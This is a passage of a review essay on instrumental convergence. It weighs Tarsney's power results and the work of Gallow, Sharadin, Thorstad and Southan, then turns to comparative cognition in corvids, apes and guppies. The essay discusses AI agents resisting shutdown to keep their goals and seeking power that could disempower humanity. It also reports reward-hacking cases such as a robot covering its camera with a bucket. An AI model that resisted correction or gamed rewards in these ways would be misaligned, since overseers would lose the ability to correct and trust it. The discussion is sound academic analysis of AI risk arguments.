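where the maximum is over actions and the average E is over what the agent might learn. On the left the agent learns x and then chooses the best action for it. On the right it has to choose one action for every x. An agent that learns x first can always pick that same action anyway, so the left side is never smaller. In Tarsney's terms, learning never removes a lottery from the available set.

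The theorem assumes that the information is free and that the agent does not value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake. Bostrom adds that other agents must not be able to see into the agent's mind. If a rival can tell that the robot has read the sign and moves the exit in response, the robot might have done better not to look. Information that would never change a decision has no value, so the theorem supports a preference for useful information but not general curiosity.

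### Where the ranking runs out

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely rank them. The two relations that allow relabelling cover more choices but still leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking, such as one that gives every position a number, can be convergent in even the weak sense while its strict preferences are strictly convergent, unless one knows more about how agents get their goals.

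The proof uses two kinds of power over a list of outcomes. If the list has ten outcomes, a *veto* rules out one and gives each of the other nine a probability of 1/9. A *boost* raises the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and gives each of the others a probability of 1/12. An agent that assigns utility 1 to nine of the outcomes and 0 to the tenth prefers the veto, because its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 11/12 with the boost. An agent that assigns utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest prefers the boost, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4, compared with 1/9 for the veto.

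The conditions on random utility functions don't determine which kind of agent is more common. Most agents will choose the veto if most are easy to please, and the boost if most are hard to please. Calling one of these options more powerful therefore requires knowing something about the agents' goals. Turner and colleagues can assign every state a numerical power only because they first specify a distribution of reward functions.

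The problem shrinks as the available power grows. An agent with *absolute power* can bring about any outcome with certainty. It needs neither a veto nor a boost, because it can select its favourite outcome. No other position gives any agent, whether easy or hard to please, a higher expected utility. Perfect control is unattainable, but expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as well off.

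Whether an agent tries to get such power still depends on its chance of success and on what it would give up. Suppose its favourite outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.1 should then try if its chance of success is above 10%, but one whose prospects are worth 0.95 should try only if the chance is above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to machines that have a good chance of near-absolute power than to machines in a world of many competing agents. In such a world, pursuing power is risky and can rule out other things an agent might value, such as a quiet life.

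Tarsney's definition also allows for power that takes nothing from others. If a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would agree to any toppings another suggested, then each has absolute power over the order. They compete for power only when they want different toppings and are no longer willing to give way. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power becomes trying to disempower others.

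## The view that rationality alone predicts few shared means

Philosophers who doubt instrumental convergence often accept that resources and abilities are useful for many goals, but they doubt that rationality alone leads agents to pursue them. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) illustrates the difference between having a means and pursuing it. Most people could make good use of a billion dollars, but few set out to become billionaires. The money might well help Gallow with many aims, but getting it would take time that Gallow values more than the money, and the attempt could fail.

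In his definition, Bostrom infers the pursuit claim from the usefulness claim, and Gallow rejects that inference. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would give up to pursue it, how likely it is to succeed, what would happen if it failed and what else it could do. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible could first improve its own mind, invent something or accumulate resources, but each of these would delay the milk.

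Suppose that building a fast cart takes the agent an hour and saves four minutes on every trip. The cart saves time overall only if the agent makes more than fifteen trips, so building it to deliver one quart of milk would waste time. The argument that technology is a convergent means therefore requires some reason to think that most goals resemble a long series of deliveries more than a single one.

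One answer is that a superintelligent agent would nearly always acquire resources and technology because the downsides of doing so would be so small. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. This seems only partly right, because a faster and more skilful agent would spend less time on the cart and fail less often, whatever it wanted. But how much an hour's delay matters depends on the goal, and for the milk it matters a lot.

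Thorstad distinguishes three claims. The first two, *goal realization* and *goal pursuit*, correspond to the usefulness and pursuit claims. The third, *catastrophic goal pursuit*, is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some means so far that humanity would permanently lose its power if they succeeded. Thorstad would find money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Very few people want to rule the world, and only partly because they would be unlikely to succeed. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend on catastrophic goal pursuit, so evidence that agents sometimes gather resources is not enough to support them.

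### Better than what?

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* reaches a similar conclusion by examining what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural definition is that the action makes success more likely, but this needs a baseline. One proposal compares the probability of success just after the action with that just before it. Suppose Artie, an academic, wants tenure. His chance is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes occasionally, and 0.1% if he never publishes. Artie is conscientious, so the probabilities that he will choose these courses are 88%, 10% and 2%, which makes his overall chance of tenure about 91%. If he decides to publish occasionally, it falls to 75%, so by this definition publishing occasionally works against tenure. That is absurd, since never publishing would be far worse.

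Sharadin's remedy is to specify what the action is being compared with. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The same change makes some alarming claims harmless. For almost any goal a man called Brett might have, he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this is a reason to fear him only if those are likely to be his only two options.

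On this view, the claim that nearly every agent has reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources is incomplete because it does not specify the alternative. If the alternative is to acquire none, the claim is plausible but not very worrying, because agents will rarely face that choice. Guaranteeing every agent a moderate income could ensure this. If the alternative is to acquire a moderate amount, the claim would be worrying if true, but it is false for many goals. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and having a million would prevent a person from achieving the goal of being middle class.

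Bostrom's agent, which has its 32 paperclips but keeps using resources to check the count, partly answers this view. A millionaire who wanted gum could send someone ahead to make sure the shop was open, so the extra money might make getting the gum slightly more certain. However, nobody could earn a million dollars in time to buy gum right now. The disagreement is over whether the added certainty is worth the time and resources needed to get it, which depends on the goal and the situation.

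Bostrom's favourite examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources would always be useful. Sharadin grants that having extreme resources would help with such goals, but pursuing them may not, because it is harder than pursuing moderate resources and can fail in worse ways. And nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended.

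Sharadin also considers a definition on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Counting a grain of sand promotes the goal of counting all the sand on a beach, but acquiring a warehouse doesn't, because the count stays the same. This definition favours the sceptic too much because it excludes clear instrumental subgoals, such as fetching a key, which doesn't make the world more like one in which the fern has water. Sharadin notes that defenders of this definition usually combine it with one based on probability, but then the problem of comparison returns.

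### Drawing desires at random

Milk and gum are only two goals, but Bostrom's claim is about a wide range. Gallow therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants and that its desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In this model, a *world* is a complete way things could turn out. Each world W has a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies the agent's desires.

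Gallow puts three main conditions on the draw. The average value of D(W), written μ, is the same for every world. The probabilities are symmetric around μ, so a world's value is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it. The values are also independent, so knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

The amount of detail in a world also matters. In a *small-world* decision, two different acts can lead to the same world. In a *grand-world* decision, each world includes the act that brought it about, so different acts always lead to different worlds, and the agent may care which act it performed. Gallow prefers grand worlds because that is the kind real agents live in. An agent that loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt its calculation to seize computers, even if doing so would give it more digits in the end.

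This choice removes much of the support for survival as a shared means. Tarsney's argument for survival treats being destroyed and surviving idly as equivalent, but in a grand-world decision they are different worlds, and an agent could prefer either. How much this matters depends on how many agents would care about the difference.

### What holds in a one-off decision

For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. This alone doesn't show how common each kind of desire is, but Gallow's main result is that the agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A, however one describes the acts.

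Any set of desires can be reflected around μ, so that a world 3 points above the average ends up 3 points below it. The reflected desires are as likely as the originals, and an agent with them would reverse its preference between A and B. Every set of desires that favours A therefore has an equally likely counterpart that favours B.

No act in a one-off decision therefore has more than an even chance of being the best, because it must beat every other act and has only an even chance of beating any one of them. Gallow also proves a lower limit for grand-world decisions. With n acts available, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. This minimum is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four, and about 0.1% for eleven.

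Between those limits the acts can differ. Gallow shows this by adding the assumption that each D(W) comes from the same bell curve. The agent's expected utility for an act is then an average over the worlds the act might lead to, and averages over many worlds vary less than a single value does. The spread is proportional to

‖P‖ = √(P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + …),

where P(W) is the probability of world W if the agent performs the act. An act with one certain result has a ‖P‖ of 1. For a toss-up between two results it is about 0.71, and for an act with ten equally likely results about 0.32. A larger ‖P‖ means that the act leaves less to chance, and Gallow proves that this makes it more likely to be chosen.

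Suppose an agent can choose among three acts. One has a certain result, and each of the other two could lead to any of millions of results. Almost whatever the agent wants, the two uncertain acts will be worth close to the average, μ. The certain act beats both if its result is better than average, which happens half the time. Its chance of being the best act is therefore close to 50%, and the chance for each uncertain act is close to 25%. The certain act is also the worst of the three half the time, because its result is just as likely to be below average.

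### How small a bias can be

Gallow counts an act as a convergent means if its probability is above 1 in n, the probability each of the n available acts would have if all were equally likely. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three acts have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. The first counts as a convergent means, although the agent will more often do one of the other two.

The test becomes weaker as the number of options grows. With a thousand possible acts, the baseline probability is 0.1%, so an act with twice that probability has a 0.2% chance. Gallow compares this to asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. People are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 because they like round numbers, but they are very unlikely to say either. When Gallow posted a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on a forum for comments, a commenter suggested that an agent with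 a bias against chance would get rid of other agents because they make the world hard to predict. Gallow replied that even if this were right, the agent would still be very unlikely to do so.

Gallow also doubts the suggestion. A plan to eliminate humanity would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict, so the plan could leave a great deal to chance. An agent that improves its own thinking may also leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. If the agent is new and disruptive, even its survival could make the future less predictable. So this bias gives little reason to expect agents to pursue the means on Bostrom's list.

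### Keeping desires and keeping choices open

The other two biases appear when an agent makes several decisions in a row, and they can be much larger. Suppose an agent will soon choose between a and b, but can first keep its present desires or change to new ones that would make it choose a. If it changes them, the outcome will be "changed and got a". If it keeps them, it can pick the better of "kept and got a" and "kept and got b". When the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so keeping its desires is better two times in three.

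Gallow describes an exception, an agent that wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes it want to push only the right one, and pushing the right one changes it back. The agent's present goal gives it no reason to keep that goal. Still, Gallow thinks the mechanism behind the two-in-three result is general enough to apply to many decisions, and calls keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent biased toward keeping its present desires might resist people who wanted to shut it down to change its desires.

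A similar calculation favours keeping choices open. Suppose that each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and the plans differ in nothing else, the first prize is the best one time in ten, so the agent waits on the first day nine times in ten. The reasoning is the same as in the corridor with three rooms on the right, and Gallow reaches the same conclusion here as the power-seeking theorems.

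How the agent handles time makes little difference in this game. A *resolute* agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses its first step accordingly. It waits because the best of the nine later prizes is usually better than the first one.

However, a bias towards having further choices is different from a bias towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If there are at most nine rounds, the agent has ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with roulette. A resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any plan therefore has a 90% chance of playing roulette in the first round. Playing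 in every round would give it about an 81% chance of dying. A sophisticated agent is also biased towards playing, though less strongly.

The example's logic is fair, but it is an odd picture of survival because staying safe ends all further choice, whereas a survivor ordinarily has more choices to make. If the safe option led to a hundred later decisions, the count would favour safety. The example does show that the bias comes from the structure of the decision, not from survival as such. Gallow adds that having more options is not always worthwhile, because they take longer to consider and can cause resentment in those who have fewer.

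### One plan or many plans with the same first step

A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that the relevant question is how often the best plan begins with a given action, not how single plans compare. In the commenter's example, an agent has a million steps ahead of it in a world described by a thousand numbers. An ordinary action changes one of those numbers by 0.01, but if the agent improves its technology first, each later action can change a number by 0.1. Any one plan that begins with the improvement may be no more likely to be preferred than any one plan that doesn't, yet the best plan could nearly always begin with the improvement.

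Gallow had already answered an earlier form of the objection by arguing that there are two opposing biases. If an early step leads to more choices, more plans contain it, but those plans may also be harder to predict, which counts against them. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter then proposed a case with no uncertainty in which improving technology leaves the number of later actions unchanged, so that neither bias applies.

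A smaller example shows where the disagreement lies. An agent has three turns with a dial that starts at 0. On the first turn it can move the dial up 1, move it down 1 or upgrade its tool. On each of the other two turns it moves the dial up or down, by 10 if it has upgraded and by 1 if it hasn't. There are twelve plans, and four of them begin with the upgrade. If each complete history gets its own independent value from the same distribution, the best plan begins with the upgrade one time in three, so there is no bias toward upgrading. But an agent that wants the dial to end as high or as low as possible will always upgrade, while one that wants it to end at 1 won't.

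So the commenter is right that equal odds between single plans do not settle how common a first step is. But the upgrade is attractive only if the agent cares more about where the dial ends up than about the route, and values far-off positions enough. Gallow's independence condition excludes such preferences. Other commenters on *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to the condition itself, because an agent that likes one world will probably like a very similar one. This seems a serious weakness, since it would be strange for a paperclip maker to be delighted by a million paperclips and indifferent to a million and one. Gallow defended the condition as the most natural reading of the idea that an agent might want anything, and asked critics to propose a better one. Any better condition will have to include some information about what agents want.

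### Dreamland

Thorstad raises a related problem for Turner and colleagues, whose theorems count how many relabelled versions of a reward function favour each option. Suppose a very patient robot can settle permanently in one of three workrooms or be switched off. If no two rewards are equal, being off is best in a quarter of the relabellings.

The builders now replace the single off state with seven harmless states, which Thorstad calls *Dreamland*. There the robot only counts sheep, and it can move freely among the seven states but never leave them. The robot now has ten places to settle, and the best of them is in Dreamland seven times in ten. By the same count that predicted that robots would avoid being switched off, most robots would now choose Dreamland.

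Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two replies, and both are awkward. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then anyone worried about a robot that resists shutdown could build it a Dreamland. Thorstad therefore doubts that the threat is *durable*, meaning that it would survive an easy technical fix. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that the seven states are almost the same and value them almost equally. The seven would then count as roughly one, and the chance of entering Dreamland would fall back to about one in four. But such an agent may also treat similar states alike outside Dreamland. For example, a robot that cares only about the fern would value the two fernless rooms equally.

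The theorems are still true, since they describe what holds across all relabellings of a given set of states. But counting relabellings predicts behaviour only if agents' goals distinguish the states about as finely as the model does. A defender could say that people build machines with goals that depend on differences in the outside world, such as how much milk arrived, while no one would train a machine to prefer one imaginary sheep to another. This defence is sensible, but it relies on knowing which goals agents are likely to have, and the count was meant to work without that knowledge.

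Gallow's bias towards certainty likewise depends on how the outcomes are described. If a modeller divides one certain result into ten equally likely varieties, ‖P‖ falls from 1 to 0.32 and the act becomes less likely to be chosen, even if nothing in the agent's situation has changed.

Thorstad objects, under the name *premise shifting*, that the theorems address the wrong step of the argument. They support the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would make a dangerous agent harder to stop but doesn't show that it would try to disempower anyone. In Turner and colleagues' sense of power, even an agent that wants to save whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them. The objection is weaker against Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorem is about taking resources.

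### Are trained goals like random draws?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that relabelled goals are *motivationally inert*. An agent acts on the values it has, so it is unclear why it matters what the agent would do if someone shuffled them. The most natural answer is that slightly different training could have given the agent the shuffled values.

Thorstad tests this answer on a person who can help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the outcomes, a crime gets the highest value. This doesn't mean that a decent person had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making anyone more dangerous. Thorstad expects something similar to hold for a superintelligent agent with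 good, if imperfect, training and a capacity for moral learning.

Thorstad acknowledges that training can go wrong. One agent was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was rewarded for how high the top of a red toy brick was when it let go, and it turned the brick on its end instead of stacking it on a blue one. Thorstad argues that these were simple systems with crude rewards, and that a system trained on most of human writing would understand that people wanted neither result. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

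That exchange is weak evidence. It shows that the model could describe the right choice when asked, but a system can know what people want and still act differently when pursuing a task. A much stronger, more general point is that designers select, reward and test systems, and the goals that survive this will be nothing like a random sample of all possible goals. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?* went further and argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is by how often actual training methods produce them.

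The same point weakens Gallow's conclusions. If trained goals are not random, trained agents could have a strong tendency to seek resources even though agents with randomly drawn goals have little. Training might favour modest goals that end when the task does. It might also favour open-ended ones, since companies pay for systems that keep making progress on long projects. Gallow mentions the worry that an agent trained for a task would probably want to do that task, but sets it aside to give Bostrom's argument its best chance. The paper ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want.

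### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Gallow finds some support for goal preservation, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require it. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, because they are supposed to apply to agents with any ends. According to the paper, giving up a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it still has. For example, by the time an agent that gave up the goal of making paperclips fails to make them, it no longer has that goal.

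In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. According to the paper, it isn't irrational for her to leave the button alone. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is neglecting a means she knows is necessary, even if she no longer has the goal on the second day.

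Other readers state the argument in terms of utility. Let V₀ be what the agent values now, Vₜ what it will value at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) judges the whole future by its present goal. Suppose it can make ten paperclips a day for two days, but one way of making the first ten also changes its goal to making cakes. By its present goal, changing is worth 10 and staying a paperclip-maker is worth 20, so it keeps its goal. An agent that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges each day by the goal it will have on that day. It has no such reason to keep its goal, and would do best to adopt one that was very easy to satisfy.

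In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan replies that the argument assumes neither formula and concludes only that agents would not be irrational to change their goals, not that they will. Southan agrees that preserving a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational. Another reader, Seth Herd, thinks the argument depends on goals that involve no desire for the result, and doubts that these are goals at all. Southan has accepted that this point needs more work.

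The critics seem to be right about agents that maximise expected utility in the usual sense, because such an agent ranks its present options, including their later effects, by its present values. The paper's argument has force for agents that are rational in a less demanding sense. Whether a real system judges later changes to itself by its present goal then depends on how that system works. Southan grants in the discussion that AI systems might keep their goals because they resemble people in this respect, but points out that this would be a different and narrower argument than Bostrom's.

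### Is power useful by definition?

Gallow also objects to claims that all agents want power. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is obviously useful. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if an agent can have them without giving anything up, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will acquire either. Power defined this way also differs from one agent to the next, so one agent can gain it without another losing any.

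Tarsney quotes and answers this charge. Tarsney's own definitions do not refer to what the agent wants, so they are not relative to its ends in the way Gallow describes. The results are simple, but they imply things that a definition alone would not, such as that agents will sometimes take risks for power. They also give a single explanation for seeking survival and free information, which look like unrelated goals.

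This answers the charge of triviality, but not the objection that gaining power has drawbacks. An agent that will accept some risk for more power may still refuse the risk it actually faces. Real options seldom fit the definitions exactly, but Tarsney points out that Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never free, and that results about infinitely repeated games are informative too. Such idealised results help when reality is close to the ideal, which one has to check case by case.

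Testing this view on trained systems would require knowing what they value, what other options they have, what they must give up to obtain a means and how likely they are to succeed. Experiments can vary some of these factors. In the museum basement, a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 does better to fetch the key than to force the door as long as the trip to the key takes no more than ten steps. A researcher could move the key further away, one step at a time, and record when robots trained for different jobs stop fetching it. If robots with unrelated jobs kept fetching it at distances where it no longer helped, that would suggest the tendency came from training rather than from reasoning about means. If each robot stopped when the trip became too long for its own job, a researcher would need to know the job to predict the behaviour.

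## The view that environments, more than ends, select for shared abilities

Natural selection shapes animals' abilities much as training shapes a machine's. A crow that can find the food it hid in autumn is more likely to survive and breed than one that forgets, whether or not either bird can reason about winter. Many researchers in comparative cognition, which compares the minds of different species, argue that crows, parrots and apes have similar abilities because their ancestors faced similar problems.

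This view also predicts where an ability should be missing, and it doesn't require counting the goals that a means would serve. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, describe complex cognition as a demanding and inefficient way of acting. An animal that has to learn about the world starts breeding later than one that relies on inborn routines. The benefits of flexible thinking outweigh this delay only where the surroundings are complex and change quickly. According to *Nematode mind* (2025), a review of research on learning in roundworms, learning is most useful when conditions vary within a generation but are still fairly predictable, since an animal couldn't use what it had learned if everything changed from one hour to the next.

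In both crows and apes, selection favours traits that lead to more descendants. Comparing species can therefore show how much the environment matters when that standard stays the same, but not what agents built to different standards would have in common.

### Crows, parrots, apes and octopuses

In 2004 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton proposed that corvids, the crow family, evolved intelligence comparable to that of the great apes. They argued that both groups share causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (thinking ahead to future events). Some members of both groups make tools and outmanoeuvre their companions, and both groups have large brains for their body size.

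Cognitive abilities don't fossilize, so the evidence about a common ancestor's abilities has to come from living species. In one test, an experimenter puts food in a small cup, moves the cup behind a screen, tips the food out there and shows the animal the empty cup. The animal has to infer that the food is behind the screen. Great apes, corvids and parrots can do this, according to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020). Four species of lemur find the food only if they see it move, and ring doves lose track of it once it moves inside a container. If the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had the ability, many lineages must have lost it. The simpler explanation is that a few lineages gained it separately.

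Seed and colleagues date that ancestor to about 280 million years ago, while *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills* (Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs, 2014) dates it to 296 million. Its descendants' brains look very different, with cells arranged in layers in the outer part of a mammal's brain and in clusters in a bird's. Seed and colleagues compare this to the difference between bird and bat wings. All the bones of a bird's forelimb support its wing, whereas a bat's wing stretches across four long fingers, which suggests that the two animals evolved flight separately. Seed and colleagues argue that if crows and apes really have similar intelligence, the difference in their brains suggests that it evolved separately too.

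Parrots and crows are also only distantly related. Osvath and colleagues estimate that they last shared an ancestor 96 million years ago, about as long ago as dolphins and apes did (94 million years).

Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are far more distantly related. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Yet cuttlefish do well on tests that require waiting for better food, as Dunbar and Shultz (2025) note in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*. Some of the usual explanations of intelligence also fit cephalopods badly, since most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two.

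### Means that evolution made rewarding

Evolution can turn a useful means into a final goal. If exploring often led an animal's ancestors to food, selection would have favoured those that found exploring rewarding, and their descendants would value exploring for its own sake. This resembles conditioned reinforcement, except that the animal inherits the preference instead of learning it.

Curiosity is the clearest example. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys learned to take apart a mechanical puzzle and kept doing so without getting food for it. Knowing how objects come apart is useful to an animal that has to open fruit and seed pods, but the monkeys could learn this without planning to open anything.

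Hoarding shows why such a preference might work better than reasoning. Animals discount delayed rewards. If a jay discounted by 5% a day, a meal 100 days away would have about 0.6% of the value of a meal now. Even if food were ten times as valuable in winter, a jay that weighed the two meals would eat the acorn at once. Enjoying hiding acorns would lead it to store them despite this discounting. Discounting usually makes sense because a delayed reward may never arrive. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) point out in *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* that another animal might take it first or a predator might interrupt the wait. An inherited urge to store food lets a bird stay impatient about most things and still have food in winter.

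The same reasoning could apply to status. High rank helps an animal get food and mates, so selection could favour animals that find winning contests rewarding. *Why are ravens smart* (Bugnyar, 2023) describes young male ravens that join in when a dominant bird attacks another, and use the occasion to challenge birds that rank above them. Ravens that sought rank only for better access to food would behave in much the same way, so the behaviour doesn't show that they value rank for itself.

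If several species share a preference of this kind, that is evidence that they have similar histories. It doesn't show that any rational agent in the same place would want the same things.

### Food and company

Researchers disagree about which problems selected for intelligence in apes and corvids. Some explanations concern food. The anthropologist Katharine Milton suggested that fruit-eating primates needed large brains to remember which trees would have ripe fruit and when. Other researchers emphasise food that animals have to dig up, crack open or pull out of holes, or the many steps that such work involves. A gorilla eating nettles, for example, uses each hand for a different job, in a fixed order.

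Corvids face comparable problems. Few depend on ripe fruit, but a bird that hides perishable food in thousands of places also has to keep track of where and when to look. Seed and colleagues cite a review that found more than 170 kinds of plant and animal in the diet of rooks, which get over half their food by digging. The two groups are less alike in their use of tools. All great apes make and use them, but the New Caledonian crow is the only corvid reported to do so routinely in the wild. This may be because a beak can already do much of what an ape needs a tool for.

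The other group of explanations concerns social life. An animal in a stable group has to keep track of who outranks whom, who supports whom and who might steal its food. The psychologist Robin Dunbar, the best-known defender of this idea, bases it partly on the finding that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. Studies of birds provide some support. Pinyon jays, which live in flocks of up to 500, are better at inferring a ranking from comparisons between pairs than western scrub-jays, which live in small family groups.

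Ravens show how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Bugnyar's group has followed about 650 ravens around a wildlife park in the Austrian Alps, where they steal food from the boars, bears and wolves. Up to 100 feed there at a time in winter, and as few as ten or so in summer. Some stay for years while others come and go, and the feeding groups have a clear hierarchy. Bugnyar estimates that these ravens can cope with the ranks of at least 200 others, though they might judge rank partly from size or posture. Ravens call others to a carcass because a group can overcome the pair that defends the territory. Finding food is largely a social problem for these birds, and Bugnyar thinks it is still unclear why corvids evolved their abilities.

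### A test on 36 species

Most experiments on animal intelligence involve a single species and a task designed for it, which makes it hard to compare species. In 2014, Evan MacLean, Brian Hare and Charles Nunn led a team of 58 scientists that gave the same two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. Yong (2014) describes the study in *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence*.

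The first test was the *A-not-B test*, which the psychologist Jean Piaget used with infants. An animal repeatedly found food under one of three cups, then watched the experimenter move the food to another cup. Animals that searched under the old cup had failed to suppress a habit. In the second test, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one. The animal still had to go round to the end, though it could now see the food straight ahead.

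Species with larger brains in absolute terms scored higher, but neither brain size relative to the body nor group size predicted the scores. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, and absolute brain size and dietary variety together accounted for about 82% of the variation in scores. These results favour the foraging explanation, but MacLean expected that tests of other skills might give different results. For instance, group size might matter more for learning from others.

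Dunbar objected that the tests were "straight ecological or foraging tasks and nothing more", so a link with diet was unsurprising. The primatologist Richard Byrne trusted the results because the tasks were too simple to depend much on a species' special skills. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, doubted that the results explained how self-control evolved. Holding back a useless movement is different from giving up something now for something better later, which is what many researchers mean by self-control.

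In 2025 Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed the primate data using a method that clusters measurements that rise and fall together. Across 18 species, scores on the A-not-B test clustered with group size and daily travel distance, while the share of fruit in the diet clustered separately. Scores on the cylinder test were more closely associated with fruit. Dunbar and Shultz suggest that a monkey in a large group needs self-control to stay with the others, since it has to stop feeding when they move on and keep moving when it would rather eat. Baboon groups do split up more often when they are larger and travel further.

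This reanalysis does not settle the dispute. In 2014 Dunbar dismissed both tests as foraging tasks, but he now uses one of them as evidence for the social explanation. MacLean's team had found a link with the variety of foods in the diet and none with the share of fruit. Dunbar and Shultz tested the share of fruit and the size of the home range, but not dietary variety. They also did not correct for similarity between related species, saying that earlier analyses had found no such effect, though averaging the species within each genus gave similar results.

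They also conclude that only monkeys and apes have the kind of self-control that the A-not-B test measures. Evidence from crows makes this doubtful. Bastos and Taylor report that New Caledonian crows did badly on the test at first, but did about as well as great apes after being trained to follow a human hand as it moved food among cups. The crows may have failed at first because they couldn't follow the hand.

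Birds also complicate the result about brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that three corvid species matched great apes at holding back a movement, despite having far smaller brains. MacLean's sample included few birds. The link between diet and self-control is uncertain too. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) reports that pheasants that did poorly on versions of the cylinder test and similar tasks ate a wider range of foods. This counts against a simple rule that varied diets go with self-control, although differences between individual pheasants need not follow the same pattern as differences between species.

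### What brains and learning cost

Most animals have little capacity for flexible thinking, which is puzzling if it is so useful. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (2015) lists three possible reasons why a species might not evolve better learning: better learners may gain no advantage, selection may have no suitable inherited differences to act on, or the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. Breeding experiments can help distinguish these reasons.

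In one such experiment, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size. They ranked 75 pairs in each of three populations by brain size relative to body size, and bred from the offspring of the top and bottom quarters. After two generations, the brains of the two lines differed by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. The large-brained females did better at a task involving numbers. But large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young, as Bushwick reports in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost*.

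A larger brain helped guppies in some conditions but not in others. Later experiments found that large-brained guppies survived better among predators and were better at finding their way and switching to a new rule. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020), females had to choose between two colours while the experimenters reversed the correct answer ten times, and brain size did not predict how they learned. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the original number task showed better learning at all, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that conclusion in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, quoted in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, warned against extending the conclusion beyond guppies, since large brains may have different drawbacks in other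 species.

Fruit flies offer a more direct test because researchers have bred them for learning itself. Flies bred to learn better died younger and competed less well for food as larvae. Conversely, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning Ability and Longevity* that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well than ordinary flies when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Flies that had adapted over generations to poor food also learned less well, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008).

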